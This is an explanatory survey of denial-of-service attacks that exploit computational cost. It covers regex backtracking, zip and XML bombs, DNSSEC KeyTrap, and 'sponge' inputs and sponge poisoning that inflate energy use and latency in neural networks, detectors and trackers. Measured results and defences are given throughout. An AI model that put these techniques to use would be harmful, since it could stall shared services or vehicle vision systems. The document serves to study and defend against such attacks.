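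Memoisation keeps the backtracking but removes the repeated work. The matcher records each pair of pattern and text positions that has led to failure, and never tries that pair again. A pattern with 20 positions and a text of 10,000 characters give 200,000 pairs, so the number of steps stays near that figure. However, the record takes memory, and backreferences again break the method because the outcome then depends on more than the two positions.

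Ruby has used memoisation by default since version 3.2, released in 2022, but tests by Bhuiyan and colleagues found that some patterns still cause ReDoS. This contradicts Mahassadi and colleagues, who state that memoisation makes ReDoS impossible in Ruby. The tests ran 500 patterns that a detection tool had classed as exponential and 500 classed as polynomial on old and new versions of several languages, with all available defences switched on. The number of slow patterns fell substantially wherever developers had added a defence. Exponential cases disappeared in JavaScript and .NET but remained in Ruby and Java, and some polynomial cases remained in JavaScript and Java. Python had no built-in defence.

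### Limiting time or length, and rewriting patterns

A time limit works with any pattern, including one that nobody has recognised as slow. .NET has offered one since 2012, while PHP and Perl instead limit the amount of backtracking. The matcher has to enforce the time limit itself or run in a separate process that the system can safely stop, because an ordinary cancellation request may not take effect until the match has finished. An attacker can still make every match run for the full time allowed.

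Limiting the length of the text is easy and works well against patterns with quadratic growth. Davis and colleagues recommend it as standard practice, since the texts that slow such patterns down are often far longer than any legitimate email address or file name. With a limit of 1,000 characters, the pattern with adjacent spaces needs about 500,000 steps, or five milliseconds. The limit doesn't help with the nested pattern, which already takes far too long on 40 characters.

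Rewriting the pattern removes the ambiguity. The textbook example accepts the same texts as `^a+$`, which leaves only one way to group the letters. Real patterns are rarely this simple, and a new version may accept or reject slightly different texts, but developers still prefer this repair. Davis and colleagues reported 284 vulnerable packages to their maintainers, with examples of three kinds of repair. By the time of publication, maintainers had repaired 48 packages. They rewrote the pattern in 35, replaced it with other code in 15 and limited the input's length in three, sometimes combining two methods. Three of 37 older repairs by other developers left the program vulnerable.

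Automatic rewriting is less dependable. Mahassadi and colleagues tried a repair tool on 537 vulnerable patterns. It produced new versions of 401, and 364 of those passed a second check. Many of the new versions changed the pattern's meaning, for example by limiting repetitions to 500 where the original had no limit.

Teams that don't need backreferences should prefer a linear-time matcher because it protects against mistakes in unchecked patterns. Programs that depend on features a linear-time matcher lacks need limits on both matching time and input length.

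### Files that expand

File parsers can have a similar problem with memory and disk space. Compression replaces repeated data with short instructions to repeat it. The usual method in zip files can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10-megabyte archive may expand to 10 gigabytes. Such an archive is called a zip bomb. If it contains other archives and the program unpacks those too, the expansion factors multiply.

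XML, a text format for structured data, lets a document define an abbreviation, called an entity, and use it inside the definition of another. If there are nine levels of abbreviations above a three-letter word, and each level uses the one below it ten times, the top abbreviation stands for 10⁹ copies of the word. The document takes up less than a kilobyte, but a parser that writes out the abbreviations in full needs about three gigabytes.

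Limiting the size of uploaded files does not stop small archives or XML files that expand enormously. The program has to count the data as it expands, including anything unpacked from inner archives, and stop at a set total. It should not rely on the size stated in the archive, because the attacker wrote that figure. For XML, limiting how deeply entities (abbreviations defined in the document) are nested is not enough, because a single long entity used thousands of times also produces an enormous text. Many applications never need entities defined by the sender and can switch them off.

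### KeyTrap: a standard that required the work

Regular expressions and file formats become dangerous when patterns are careless or limits are missing. But KeyTrap, a flaw made public in 2024, affected programs that correctly followed an internet standard, DNSSEC. This standard extends the Domain Name System (DNS), in which servers called resolvers look up the numerical addresses of names such as example.org for users. DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a resolver can check that nobody has altered an answer.

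Each signature includes a key tag, a number computed from the key that made it, which helps the resolver find that key. There are only 65,536 possible tags, so two keys can share one. The standard therefore requires the resolver to try every matching key before it rejects a signature, and later guidance recommends trying every signature as well. These rules were meant to prevent one outdated signature from making a website unreachable. While an operator replaces an old key, for instance, both keys and both sets of signatures may be in circulation.

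Under these rules, if ten keys share a tag and an answer carries ten invalid signatures, the resolver performs 100 checks before giving up. An attacker can set up a domain with many more such keys and signatures, then ask a resolver to look it up. *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which one response called for nearly 200,000 checks, or about three minutes of work at just under a millisecond each.

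Of the six programs timed, PowerDNS, Stubby and Akamai's resolver stalled for about three minutes. Knot stalled for only 51 seconds because it had room for fewer keys. Unbound stalled for 1,014 seconds because it repeated the whole process five times after the first failure. BIND stalled for 58,632 seconds, more than 16 hours, because it chose the next key inefficiently. The attack multiplied the number of processor instructions Unbound executed by about two million.

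The "single packet" in many accounts of KeyTrap is a single DNS response of up to 65 kilobytes, which the network may split into several pieces. The stall times were measured on resolvers restricted to one processor core, but using several cores helped only a little. In a two-hour test on a resolver with four working threads, an average of one hostile request every seven seconds blocked 99.999% of ordinary requests. A limit on the number of requests would probably not have caught an attack at such a low rate.

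The requirement to try every key dates from 1999, and BIND's code had contained the flaw since 2000. Heftrig and colleagues reported it privately in November 2023 and then tested the developers' repairs, several of which failed. The developers began by limiting the number of failed signature checks per request. Akamai allowed 32 failures, so an attacker could still spread the work over many requests. BIND's developers allowed none, but their limit did not count the resolver's comparisons of keys with stored fingerprints. Ten requests per second that exploited this gap made BIND lose more than 72% of its ordinary traffic. Akamai then also limited the number of keys with the same tag, but still did not count valid signatures. A response with hundreds of them never triggered the limit on failures, and four requests per second for such responses blocked over 90% of ordinary traffic.

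The first fix to withstand every variant of the attack limited how much checking Akamai's resolver did, whether or not the checks succeeded. It allowed at most four keys with the same tag, 16 failed checks, and, for the kind of request that had defeated the previous version, eight checks in total. The resolver lost no ordinary requests in the tests. The limits were also well above what legitimate domains needed. Among the million most popular domains, Heftrig and colleagues found only two with keys that shared a tag, and neither had more than two such keys.

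The patched resolvers deliberately violate the standard, and a malicious request still takes more work to process than a normal one. On a patched version of Unbound, one malicious request used as much capacity as eight normal requests.

The discoverers have also proposed changes to the standard. DNS-OARC's *Long-term Solutions to KeyTrap Vulnerabilities*, the slides of their talk, suggests that servers exchange their limits on how many checks they will perform, and that every key in a domain have its own tag. Andrews, Huque and Thessalonikefs (2025) drafted a rule to end shared tags in *Collision Free Keytags for DNSSEC*, but the draft expired in September 2025. In a discussion of it on the IETF's DNS operations mailing list (2025), Philip Homburg complained that resolvers "just set random limits that seem to work most of the time", and that domain operators largely do not know those limits.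 The working group's list of drafts, *Domain Name System Operations (dnsop) Internet Drafts*, included nothing on the subject as of late May 2026.

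## The first sponge examples and what has held up

A programmer can find and read the routines where hash tables, pattern matchers and DNS resolvers slow down. A neural network runs the same code on every input, but the amount of work can depend on values that exist only while it runs, so finding the inputs that cause the most work takes measurement. Shumailov and colleagues published what they believed to be the first study of such inputs for neural networks in June 2020 and revised it heavily in May 2021. They tried many inputs, then repeatedly kept the ones that caused the most work and varied them.

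"Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks" covers white-box and black-box attackers, as well as a "blind" attacker who cannot measure the target and has to reuse inputs found on another model. The tests ran on an ordinary processor, a graphics card and a simulator of a specialised chip. The simulator counts multiplications and memory accesses and uses published figures to convert the counts into energy, but it does not estimate time.

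### Why inputs of equal size differ

Shumailov and colleagues traced the gap between inputs of equal size to two causes. The first is the number of tokens the model must process. A language model represents most common words as single tokens and breaks unfamiliar words into several. In the paper's example, the 16-character word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes 4 tokens. Misspelled by one letter as "Athazagoraphpbia", it is the same length but becomes 7 tokens. In the extreme case, every character becomes its own token.

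A longer output then multiplies the work, because each output token takes a pass that uses all the input tokens and the output so far. The paper estimates that the work grows with the number of input tokens times the number of output tokens. Suppose the input goes from 4 tokens to 7, without the customer's text getting any longer, and the output goes from 5 tokens to 50. The product rises from 20 to 350, a factor of 17.5 (10 from the output times 1.75 from the input).

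The second cause is activation sparsity. Some chips save work by skipping zeros in the activations, and some of these also compress the zeros to move less data to and from memory. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces both savings.

### Results on text

The table shows results from the 2021 version for white-box sponge examples and random strings of characters. Each figure is an amplification factor, meaning the energy or time the graphics card used on the input divided by what it used on ordinary text of the same size from the task's own test data.

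| Task | Input size | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 15 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| | 50 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 1.27 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 15 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| | 50 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 1.30 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 15 | 3.15 | 8.89 | 5.51 |
| | 50 | 13.50 | 26.64 | 20.56 |
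| English–French translation (2014 task) | 15 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 3.89 |
| English–German translation (2016 task) | 15 | 1.55 | 27.84 | 24.18 |
| English–German translation (2018 task) | 15 | 1.36 | 30.81 | 26.49 |
| English–Russian translation (2019 task) | 15 | 2.76 | 26.43 | 22.85 |

On the two short classification tasks, sponge examples used between 1.1 and 2.2 times the usual energy and barely changed the response time. An operator who watched only latency would have missed most of the effect. The pronoun task reached a factor of 27 in energy, and three of the four translation models reached 26 to 31. In the worst case, the card's energy use for one translation rose from 28 joules to 875, and the time from about a quarter of a second to more than seven seconds. (The paper labels these times as milliseconds, but 875 joules in seven milliseconds would mean a power of over 100 kilowatts, on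 a card limited to 250 watts.)

Random text was surprisingly effective. On the classification tasks at size 50, it caused about four fifths as much extra energy use as the sponge examples, and on the pronoun task about half as much. Random strings split into many tokens, so an attacker can exploit the first part of the mechanism without a search. The exception was the German translators, whose energy use rose by only 36% to 55% with random text. The search found inputs that raised it to around 30 times the normal amount, presumably because they led to very long outputs.

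The factor of 30 may depend more on the software than on the attack. In the simulator, the sponge examples for the 2016 German translator used 48,446 millijoules each, with a standard deviation of 0.06. A shorter run of the search ended at 48,447. Results this uniform suggest that the translations all reached the same maximum length. If so, a higher limit would have produced a larger factor. The paper does not discuss such a limit.

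The blind attack was much weaker. Sponge examples made for one translation model raised the graphics card's energy use by a factor of 41 on that model, but only by factors of 1.75 to 2.8 on three other models. Random text did about as well on those three. In these tests, the large increases depended on access to the target's internals or response times.

### How the baseline changed the headline

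In the abstract of the first version, Shumailov and colleagues reported that their attacks increased energy consumption by a factor of 10 to 200. The revision gives a factor of about 30. Much of the difference lies in the baseline. The grammar task at input size 15 shows what happened in the simulator:

| Version | Ordinary text | Sponge example | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 4.3 mJ | 87.1 mJ | 82.8 mJ | 20.3 |
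| May 2021 | 504.9 mJ | 583.6 mJ | 78.7 mJ | 1.16 |

The extra energy is almost the same in both versions. The revised figures appear to include a fixed 500 millijoules or so per input that the first version left out, and this alone reduces a twentyfold increase to 16%. The lower ratio is the relevant one for an operator whose system really uses that fixed energy on every request. The factor for English–German translation was about 30 in both versions.

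Later work has built on the translation results more than on any other part of the paper, and newer attacks on language models target output length directly.

### The test on Microsoft's translator

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a commercial service, Microsoft Azure's translator. They knew nothing about the model behind it and used only response times to guide their search. Each text was 50 characters long, although the service accepted up to 10,000. They sent one text at a time from a server on the same continent. Ordinary texts took 1 millisecond on average. In each of four runs, the search found texts that took several seconds. The slowest took about 6 seconds, which the paper reports as a 6,000-fold slowdown. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters.

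The experiments took around 200,000 queries, which the researchers paid for and ran at night, when electricity and cooling are cheaper. They told Microsoft about the problem and shared a draft of the paper. They then worked with Microsoft to get sponge examples added to a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US research organisation.

Latency measured from outside can include network delays and throttling as well as computation. The times Azure reported followed the same pattern as those measured by the researchers' server, so network delays do not explain the slowdown. The slowdown also reappeared each time the researchers restarted the search, which makes it unlikely that Azure was just throttling a busy account. The length of the translations suggests that Azure was doing extra computation.

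But the measurement cannot separate computation from waiting in a queue, or show how much hardware was working on the request. The paper suggests that energy use also rose by a factor in the thousands, but nobody outside Microsoft could measure that. The test also didn't measure the effect on other customers. Only one text was in progress at a time, so the service may have had plenty of spare capacity.

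The factor of 6,000 may overstate the slowdown, because it divides the slowest response, 6 seconds, by an average of 1 millisecond for ordinary responses. On the researchers' own graphics card, translating a much shorter ordinary text took 90 to 310 milliseconds. Azure may have had far faster hardware, but its average could also include answers stored from earlier requests. The researchers suspected such caching because slow texts became fast when they sent them again. If a fresh translation normally took 100 milliseconds, the factor would be 60. The 6-second delay from a 50-character input is more useful to a defender than the ratio.

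### The proposed cut-off

The paper proposes a cut-off threshold as a defence. Before deployment, the operator measures how much time or energy ordinary inputs take and sets a maximum for each run. The system stops any run that exceeds the maximum and returns an error message. An attacker can still use up to the maximum on each request.

Shumailov and colleagues did not test this defence, but their measurements show where it could work. If a hostile translation takes 30 times as much work as an ordinary one, a threshold can easily be set between them, although it is difficult to avoid rejecting unusually long legitimate requests. Image classifiers have no such gap. On one common family of networks, the researchers struggled to make sponge images that took more work than the most demanding ordinary photographs, so any threshold low enough to stop the sponges would also reject real pictures.

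A cut-off also does not help a system that needs an answer by a deadline, because it returns an error message instead. The paper recommends designing these systems for the worst case and providing a fallback. For example, a self-driving car whose vision system falls behind could slow to a stop in its lane and alert the driver.

### Image classifiers and the sparsity claim

The effect on image classifiers was small from the start. Most classifiers scale every picture to a fixed size and run the same layers on it, so an attacker can change only the number of zeros in the calculations. The 2021 version reports that simulated energy use rose by 1 to 3%. For ResNet-18, a small and widely used classifier, it rose from 51.7 to 53.4 millijoules per image.

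The first version's figure of up to 8% for images also depends on the baseline. Images of random noise leave more zeros in a network's activations than photographs do, the reverse of what happens with text. On MobileNet, a network designed for phones, sponge images used 8% more energy than noise but only 3% more than photographs.

Differences this small are hard to detect on real hardware. The graphics card's energy readings had a standard deviation of over 15%, because the card changes its speed as it heats up and cools down. On an ordinary processor, sponge images for MobileNet used 1.5% more energy, and showing that a difference existed took 100 to 300 measurements of each kind of image.

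The simulator also compares each network's energy use with zero-skipping to its energy use without it. This gives an upper limit on what an attack on sparsity can achieve:

maximum amplification factor in energy = energy without zero-skipping ÷ energy with zero-skipping on ordinary inputs

ResNet-18 uses 87.1% as much energy with zero-skipping as without, so an image that left no zeros could raise its energy use by at most 15%. DenseNet-161, a larger network, uses 71.1%, which puts its limit at 41%. DenseNet-161's true limit is lower because, by Shumailov and colleagues' calculation, about a fifth of its internal values are zero for every possible image. The attack raised DenseNet-161's energy use by 2%.

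*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) explained how sponge images reduce the number of zeros. The images found by earlier search methods had large areas of nearly uniform colour, as did the ordinary photographs that left the fewest zeros. An image network's early layers detect small patterns such as edges. A flat area has no such patterns, so the layers' outputs there cluster tightly around zero. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts these outputs by amounts fixed during training. In common networks the shift more often moves values near zero slightly upwards, which can make a whole tight cluster positive. A detailed photograph produces widely spread outputs, many of them far below zero. The same small shift leaves most of those negative, and the network then turns the negative values into zeros.

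Uniform images are sponge examples that take a fraction of a second to make, while the original search methods took between 23 minutes and more than two hours per image. In ResNet-18, 59% of the values after the zeroing step were non-zero for ordinary photographs, 67% for images from the original methods and 71% for nearly uniform images. On some other networks, the original methods did slightly better. The uniform images also worked on networks they had not been chosen for, which is to be expected if the cause is a sequence of steps that all these networks share.

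Müller and Quiring measured the share of non-zero values rather than energy, and the two are far from proportional. In the original study, a 15% rise in non-zero values in ResNet-18 raised simulated energy by only 3%. Müller and Quiring's method takes less computation to create an attack, but the possible effect is small, and they give two reasons why much stronger attacks of this kind are difficult. The input has less and less influence on the values in deeper layers, and the pattern detectors within one layer respond to different things, so no single image can set off all of them.

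### A failed reproduction and missing hardware

In *The SkipSponge Attack*, a paper on a different attack, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) report that they "failed to reproduce the results" of the original sponge work. They give this and the lack of complete public code as their reasons for not comparing their method with the original sponge examples. Their own experiments were all on image models. They don't say what they tried or how far their results fell short, so the remark alone is weak evidence.

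Müller and Quiring had more success when they reimplemented both of the original search methods. On average, their shares of non-zero values were within about 0.04 of the published ones. Most likely, the effect on sparsity is real, but an energy increase of at most about 3% is hard to reproduce in another team's set-up. Te Lintelo and colleagues did not test the translation results, so their failed attempt has no bearing on those.

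A more serious objection is that ordinary graphics processors generally don't save work by skipping zeros, so the attack has no savings to remove. Te Lintelo and colleagues add that none of the zero-skipping chips discussed in earlier sponge papers had been built; they had been tested only in simulation. However, Müller and Quiring point to mobile phone processors that exploit zeros and to software that does so on ordinary processors. An operator can tell whether this objection applies to a particular system by checking whether its chip and software skip zeros in internal values. Some graphics processors can skip zeros among a model's weights, but the weights do not change with the input.

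How well an attack works also depends on the network. Te Lintelo and colleagues replaced the step that sets negative values to zero in their models with one that only shrinks them. The models then used close to the maximum energy on every input, so an attacker had little to gain. Such a network gives up the energy savings from zeros, but its energy use is predictable.

Spiking neural networks are a better target because their energy use depends on activity by design. Their units send brief pulses, called spikes, and do most of their work when a spike arrives. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a single fixed change applied to every input raised the number of spikes by a factor of 1.33 on one dataset. This change needs no new calculation for each input, so an attacker could apply it once at the sensor. According to Gu and colleagues, changes tailored to each input raised the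 number of operations by factors of 1.5 to 2.6 while preserving at least 98% of the predictions. The energy figures were again estimated from operation counts, not measured on a chip.

### Models made expensive before deployment

An attacker who can tamper with the model itself does not need special inputs. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that pays someone else to train its image classifier. The trainer makes the network produce fewer zeros while still classifying correctly. Every ordinary image then takes more computation to process, for as long as the model is in use. The same attack is possible in federated learning, where many participants train a model together and one of them may be hostile.

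The poisoned models used almost as much energy as the architecture allows. The largest increase was in VGG16, a classifier with 138 million weights, trained to recognise attributes of faces. Zero-skipping reduced the clean model's energy use to 62.7% of what it would otherwise have been, so poisoning could raise it by a factor of at most 1.59. The actual increase was a factor of 1.57, and accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. Across the three datasets and two networks in the study, the strongest version of the attack raised energy use by factors of 1.22 to 1.57. Controlling 5% of the training updates worked about as well as controlling 15%.

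All of these results come from the simulator Shumailov and colleagues built. Evidence from real devices points to smaller effects. Te Lintelo and colleagues cite mobile phone tests by Paul and Kourtellis, in which poisoned models took 13% longer on average and drained the batteries of low-end phones 15% faster.

A buyer who checks only accuracy would accept such a model. Checking its energy use is harder, because the buyer needs to know how much a clean model would have used. In the study, clean models needed between 63% and 77% of the energy they would have used without zero-skipping, depending on the network and the data. To find this figure for a new task, the buyer would have to train a clean model, which is the work they outsourced to avoid. The attacker can also weaken the poisoning to stay under any energy limit in the contract.

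Te Lintelo and colleagues introduced SkipSponge, an attack that alters some of the biases in an already trained model. Biases are the constants that a layer adds to its sums, and the attack changes them so that fewer values end up as zeros. The attacker needs access to the model's weights and to no more than 1% of the training data. In the simulator, SkipSponge raised energy use by 1.4% to 13.1%, while sponge poisoning raised it by 0.1% to 38.6% on the same models. Sponge poisoning usually had a larger effect on image classifiers, and SkipSponge had a larger effect on models that generate or reconstruct images.

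SkipSponge changes the model's internal values much less than poisoning does, so it is harder to detect by inspecting them. But it can reduce accuracy, which the researchers allowed to fall by up to five percentage points. In the weakest case, a ResNet-18 model's accuracy fell from 57% to 52% for a 1.4% increase in energy use, so an operator would probably notice the worse answers long before the extra energy use.

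### Repairing a poisoned model

Cinà and colleagues showed that further training can reverse the poisoning if it rewards zeros instead of penalising them. In the journal version of the paper, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2025) call this prohibitively expensive for most users and describe the defence as an open problem.

te Lintelo and colleagues tried cheaper repairs. Adding random noise to the weights of the pattern-detecting layers had almost no effect on either attack. Changing the biases instead, on the assumption that the defender knows how SkipSponge works, did better. For a VGG16 model, negative noise added to the biases cut the energy increase from 4.0% to 0.4%. The same treatment barely touched sponge poisoning, which had spread its changes over the whole network, and the increase only fell from 32.6% to 32.3%.

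They also tested fine-pruning, which sets some of the model's parameters to zero and then retrains the model briefly. When it targeted the positive biases, it reduced the extra energy use from SkipSponge on one ResNet-18 model from 3.0% to 0.8%, and accuracy recovered from 87% to 91%. On a model that edits photographs of faces, it reduced the extra energy use from 4.8% to 1.3% but visibly blurred the pictures. Fine-pruning made little difference to the energy use of poisoned classifiers.

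Ordinary pruning removes weights or whole neurons that contribute little, and developers already use it to make models small enough for cheap devices. Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, tested it as a defence for models that recognise a person's activity from motion sensors. Removing 10% of the neurons from poisoned models clearly reduced energy use and response time and left accuracy about the same. Removing more saved more energy but lowered accuracy. Gu and colleagues summarise the benefit as a fall in energy use from about 4 times normal to about 1.3 times.

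That summary deserves caution. Hasan and colleagues measured energy with a software tool on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, not on a wearable device. Some readings were zero because the models used too little energy for the tool to register, and the unpoisoned model's baseline varied between runs. Pruning also made clean models use less energy, so part of the saving is unrelated to the attack. Ordinary software on such a card does not skip scattered zeros, so it is unclear why the poisoned models used four times the energy. Measuring with a power meter on a device that does skip zeros would be a much better test of pruning as a defence.

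## Vision systems and networks that adjust their own effort

Attackers can add little work to image classifiers that run every layer on every picture. They can add much more to networks that stop early on easy pictures and to object detectors, whose later stages process lists of varying length.

### Early exits

An early-exit network has small extra classifiers, called exits, attached at several depths. Each exit uses the result so far to compute a probability for each class, and the network stops if the highest probability, its measure of confidence, is above a threshold set by the developer. If no exit meets the threshold, the network runs to its last layer and outputs an answer even if its confidence is low.

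Suppose there are ten classes and the threshold is 90%. A clear photograph of a lorry might get 95% for "lorry" at the first exit, so the network stops there. A picture that gets about 10% for every class at every exit never passes the threshold, so the network runs all its layers and all its exits. Lowering the threshold would save work, but the network would give more wrong answers on pictures that really are hard.

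Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, tested this weakness with an attack called DeepSloth, which makes changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice. They scored each network's early exits by "efficacy", the area under a curve that shows what share of the test pictures has left the network by each fraction of the full computation. This area is roughly the average share of the computation that the exits save. An efficacy of 0.77 therefore means that the average picture needs 23% of the full work, which limits what an attacker can gain:

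maximum amplification factor in operations ≈ 1 ÷ (1 − efficacy on ordinary inputs)

The table gives the white-box results on two sets of test images, CIFAR-10 and the harder Tiny ImageNet. The last column is calculated from the two efficacy scores.

| Network | Pictures | Efficacy, ordinary | Efficacy, attacked | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, attacked | Factor in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
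| MSDNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 85% | 17% | 8.5 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 55% | 7% | 2.6 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 88% | 13% | 4.3 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.00 | 57% | 2% | 1.6 |
| MobileNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 87% | 12% | 5.8 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.02 | 57% | 6% | 1.7 |

The attack removed 90 to 100% of the savings in every case, but the extra work ranged from 60% to more than sevenfold. The increase was largest in the networks that normally saved the most.

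The baseline matters even more when a network is split between a small device and a server. The device runs the layers up to the first exit and sends the server only the pictures that fail the threshold. Hong and colleagues put the round trip to a nearby data centre at about 11 milliseconds and counted only that delay.

| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures sent to the server | 5% | 67% |
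| Attacked pictures sent to the server | 96% | 99.97% |
| Average latency, ordinary | 0.5 ms | 7.4 ms |
| Average latency, attacked | about 11 ms | about 11 ms |
| Amplification factor in time | about 20 | about 1.5 |

Both systems take the same time under attack. The slowdown factor is about 20 for the first and 1.5 for the second only because the first normally handles nearly everything on the device. The abstract gives a range of 1.5 to 5, but as Gu and colleagues point out in their survey, this compares the added delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each picture, not with ordinary latency.

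The basic form of DeepSloth is easy to notice because accuracy collapses along with the computational savings. A variant designed to preserve accuracy is harder to detect. It left VGG-16 with 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but an efficacy of only 0.02. Attacks that aim only for wrong answers mostly failed to slow these networks, and some made them faster, since a network that is confident in a wrong answer also exits early. By contrast, Gu and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary misclassification attacks also slowed early-exit language models used for text classification.

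The attack is hard to use in practice because altering a picture takes more computation than the victim then wastes on it. A single fixed change applied to every picture would avoid this, but it reduced efficacy by only 3 to 21%, compared with up to 3% for random noise. Attacks prepared on a different network were also weaker. Pictures made for MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, but pictures made for VGG-16 barely affected MSDNet.

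### Token pruning and expert routing

Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and process each patch as a token. Some prune tokens as they go, dropping patches, such as sky or road, that seem to contribute little to the answer. An attacker can make every patch look worth keeping. DeSparsify reports that its attack on three such designs raised the number of operations by 44 to 100% without changing the prediction.

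An attack on expert routing, which sends each token to a few of a model's many sub-networks (its "experts"), can slow a language model down without increasing the total work, so a count of operations would not reveal the problem. Operators spread the experts over several processors and expect the tokens to spread out too. If nearly all the tokens go to the same few experts, some processors have a long queue while others sit idle, and the next layer can't start until the slowest has finished. An attack called RepetitionCurse used this imbalance to raise the latency of the language model Mixtral-8x7B by a factor of 3.06, according to the survey.

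### Candidate boxes and pairwise comparison

In most object detectors, the step whose work varies is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicate boxes. *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025) explains that the duplicates arise because developers usually train detectors to match several boxes to each object. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides NMS into four steps: discarding boxes with low confidence, sorting the rest by confidence, calculating how much each pair overlaps, and removing the weaker box where the overlap is too large.

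The third step takes the most computation, because *n* boxes form *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. The detectors in the *Overload* tests could produce up to 25,200 candidates, enough for about 318 million comparisons. Normally the confidence filter removes almost all of these candidates first. The attacks raise the confidence of boxes that contain no object, so that they pass the filter. Small, scattered boxes are the worst case for common versions of NMS, because they overlap too little for NMS to remove them, and it must compare each one with all the others that remain.

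*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2023) used one fixed pattern that an attacker can add to every frame. The pattern makes a detector report objects that aren't there while still detecting the real ones, which helps the attack stay unnoticed. *Overload* later reported measurements on an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras. In the 2023 version of the paper, ordinary pictures took a median of 16.4 milliseconds on one YOLOv5 detector and 11.5 on another. Attacked pictures took about 13 and 11 times as long on average, or very roughly 210 and 130 milliseconds. On the larger detector, more than 90% of the attacked pictures produced over 20,000 false objects.

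These factors are far smaller than the growth in comparisons because a graphics processor compares many pairs at once and the rest of the detector takes the same time as before. Similarly, Gu and colleagues report an attack on a YOLOv5 detector that raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000. The number of possible pairs grew by a factor of about 36,000, but latency rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The detector then found just 18% of the objects it had found before. A gentler setting of the same attack preserved 64% of them and took 24 milliseconds.

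### How a tracker carries false objects forward

A car's vision system must estimate where objects are going as well as where they are. After detection, a tracker links the boxes in each frame to the objects from earlier frames. It predicts where each known object, or track, should be and matches these predictions to the new boxes. An unmatched box can start a new track. The tracker keeps unmatched tracks for a set number of frames, since a pedestrian who walks behind a van will probably come out again.

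This patience lets false objects pile up. Suppose a detector reports at most 100 boxes per frame and the tracker keeps lost tracks for 30 frames. If an attacker can keep introducing new false objects, the list can grow to about 3,000 tracks:

comparisons per frame = tracks × boxes = (30 × 100) × 100 = 300,000

An ordinary scene with 20 tracks and 20 boxes has 400 track-box pairs. The number of pairs can keep growing even when every frame stays within the limit of 100 boxes, because the excess tracks are in the tracker's memory.

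Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *SlowTrack*, an attack that exploits this weakness. They assumed that the attacker knows the detector fully but doesn't know the tracker's exact settings, and they tested four trackers on two video collections and three graphics cards. On average, the attack added 453.8 times the original running time to the tracking stage and 28.4 times to the whole pipeline of detector and tracker. The table shows the results for pedestrian videos on one of the cards, an RTX 2080 Ti.

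| Tracker | Slowdown of the tracking stage | Slowdown of the pipeline | Latency under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 225.5 | 50.9 | 1,082 ms |
| FairMOT | 279.5 | 38.4 | 1,731 ms |
| ByteTrack | 168.7 | 9.5 | 621 ms |
| BoT-SORT | 59.1 | 25.3 | 4,101 ms |

FairMOT raises the average for the tracking stage. It slowed by factors of 1,573 to 2,648 on driving videos, while the median over all 24 combinations is about 236. The factors are also a poor guide to the length of the delay. BoT-SORT had the smallest slowdown factor in the tracking stage but by far the longest latency, over four seconds, because it was already slow before the attack.

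To estimate the danger on the road, Ma and colleagues ran Baidu's driving software, Apollo, in a simulator. In one scenario another vehicle changed lanes, and in the other the car met traffic at a junction with a stop sign. The car crashed in 95% of runs with SlowTrack's delays, about 41% with Overload's and 20% with Phantom Sponges'. It never crashed without an attack. The researchers ran each combination of tracker, attack and scenario only ten times. More importantly, they modelled the latency and inserted it into the driving software instead of showing altered pictures to a simulated camera. The crash rates are therefore good evidence that delays of this length are dangerous in these two situations, but not that an attacker could cause such delays on a road. Ma and colleagues say it is unclear whether SlowTrack works in the physical world.

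Later measurements confirm the mechanism but show a smaller slowdown. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful embedded computer, SlowTrack raised the number of tracks held by ByteTrack from about 20 to 1,678, according to Gu and colleagues' survey. The time spent on tracking rose from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds, a factor of 43. A standard score for tracking quality fell from 57 to 1, so anyone who could check the output would have seen that something was badly wrong.

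### Detectors without NMS

Newer detectors avoid NMS. Developers train YOLOv10 and YOLO26 to give one box per object, and RT-DETR fills a fixed list of 300 slots. The network does the same work however many objects it reports, which seems to solve the problem.

*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) flooded all three detectors with false objects and timed them on the Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors' latency stayed within 1% of normal, but the trackers that process their output slowed down. The next table gives the amplification factor in time for detector and tracker together. The standard attack used one fixed pattern per detector, too faint for people to see, and the stress test allowed changes four times as large. A frame missed its deadline if it took more than 33 milliseconds, the time available at 30 frames per second.

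| Detector | Tracker | Standard attack | Stress test | Deadlines missed in the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47 | 6.90 | 62% |
| | OC-SORT | 2.11 | 13.54 | 100% |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18 | 3.10 | 0% |
| | OC-SORT | 1.37 | 5.09 | 72% |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09 | 1.90 | 26% |
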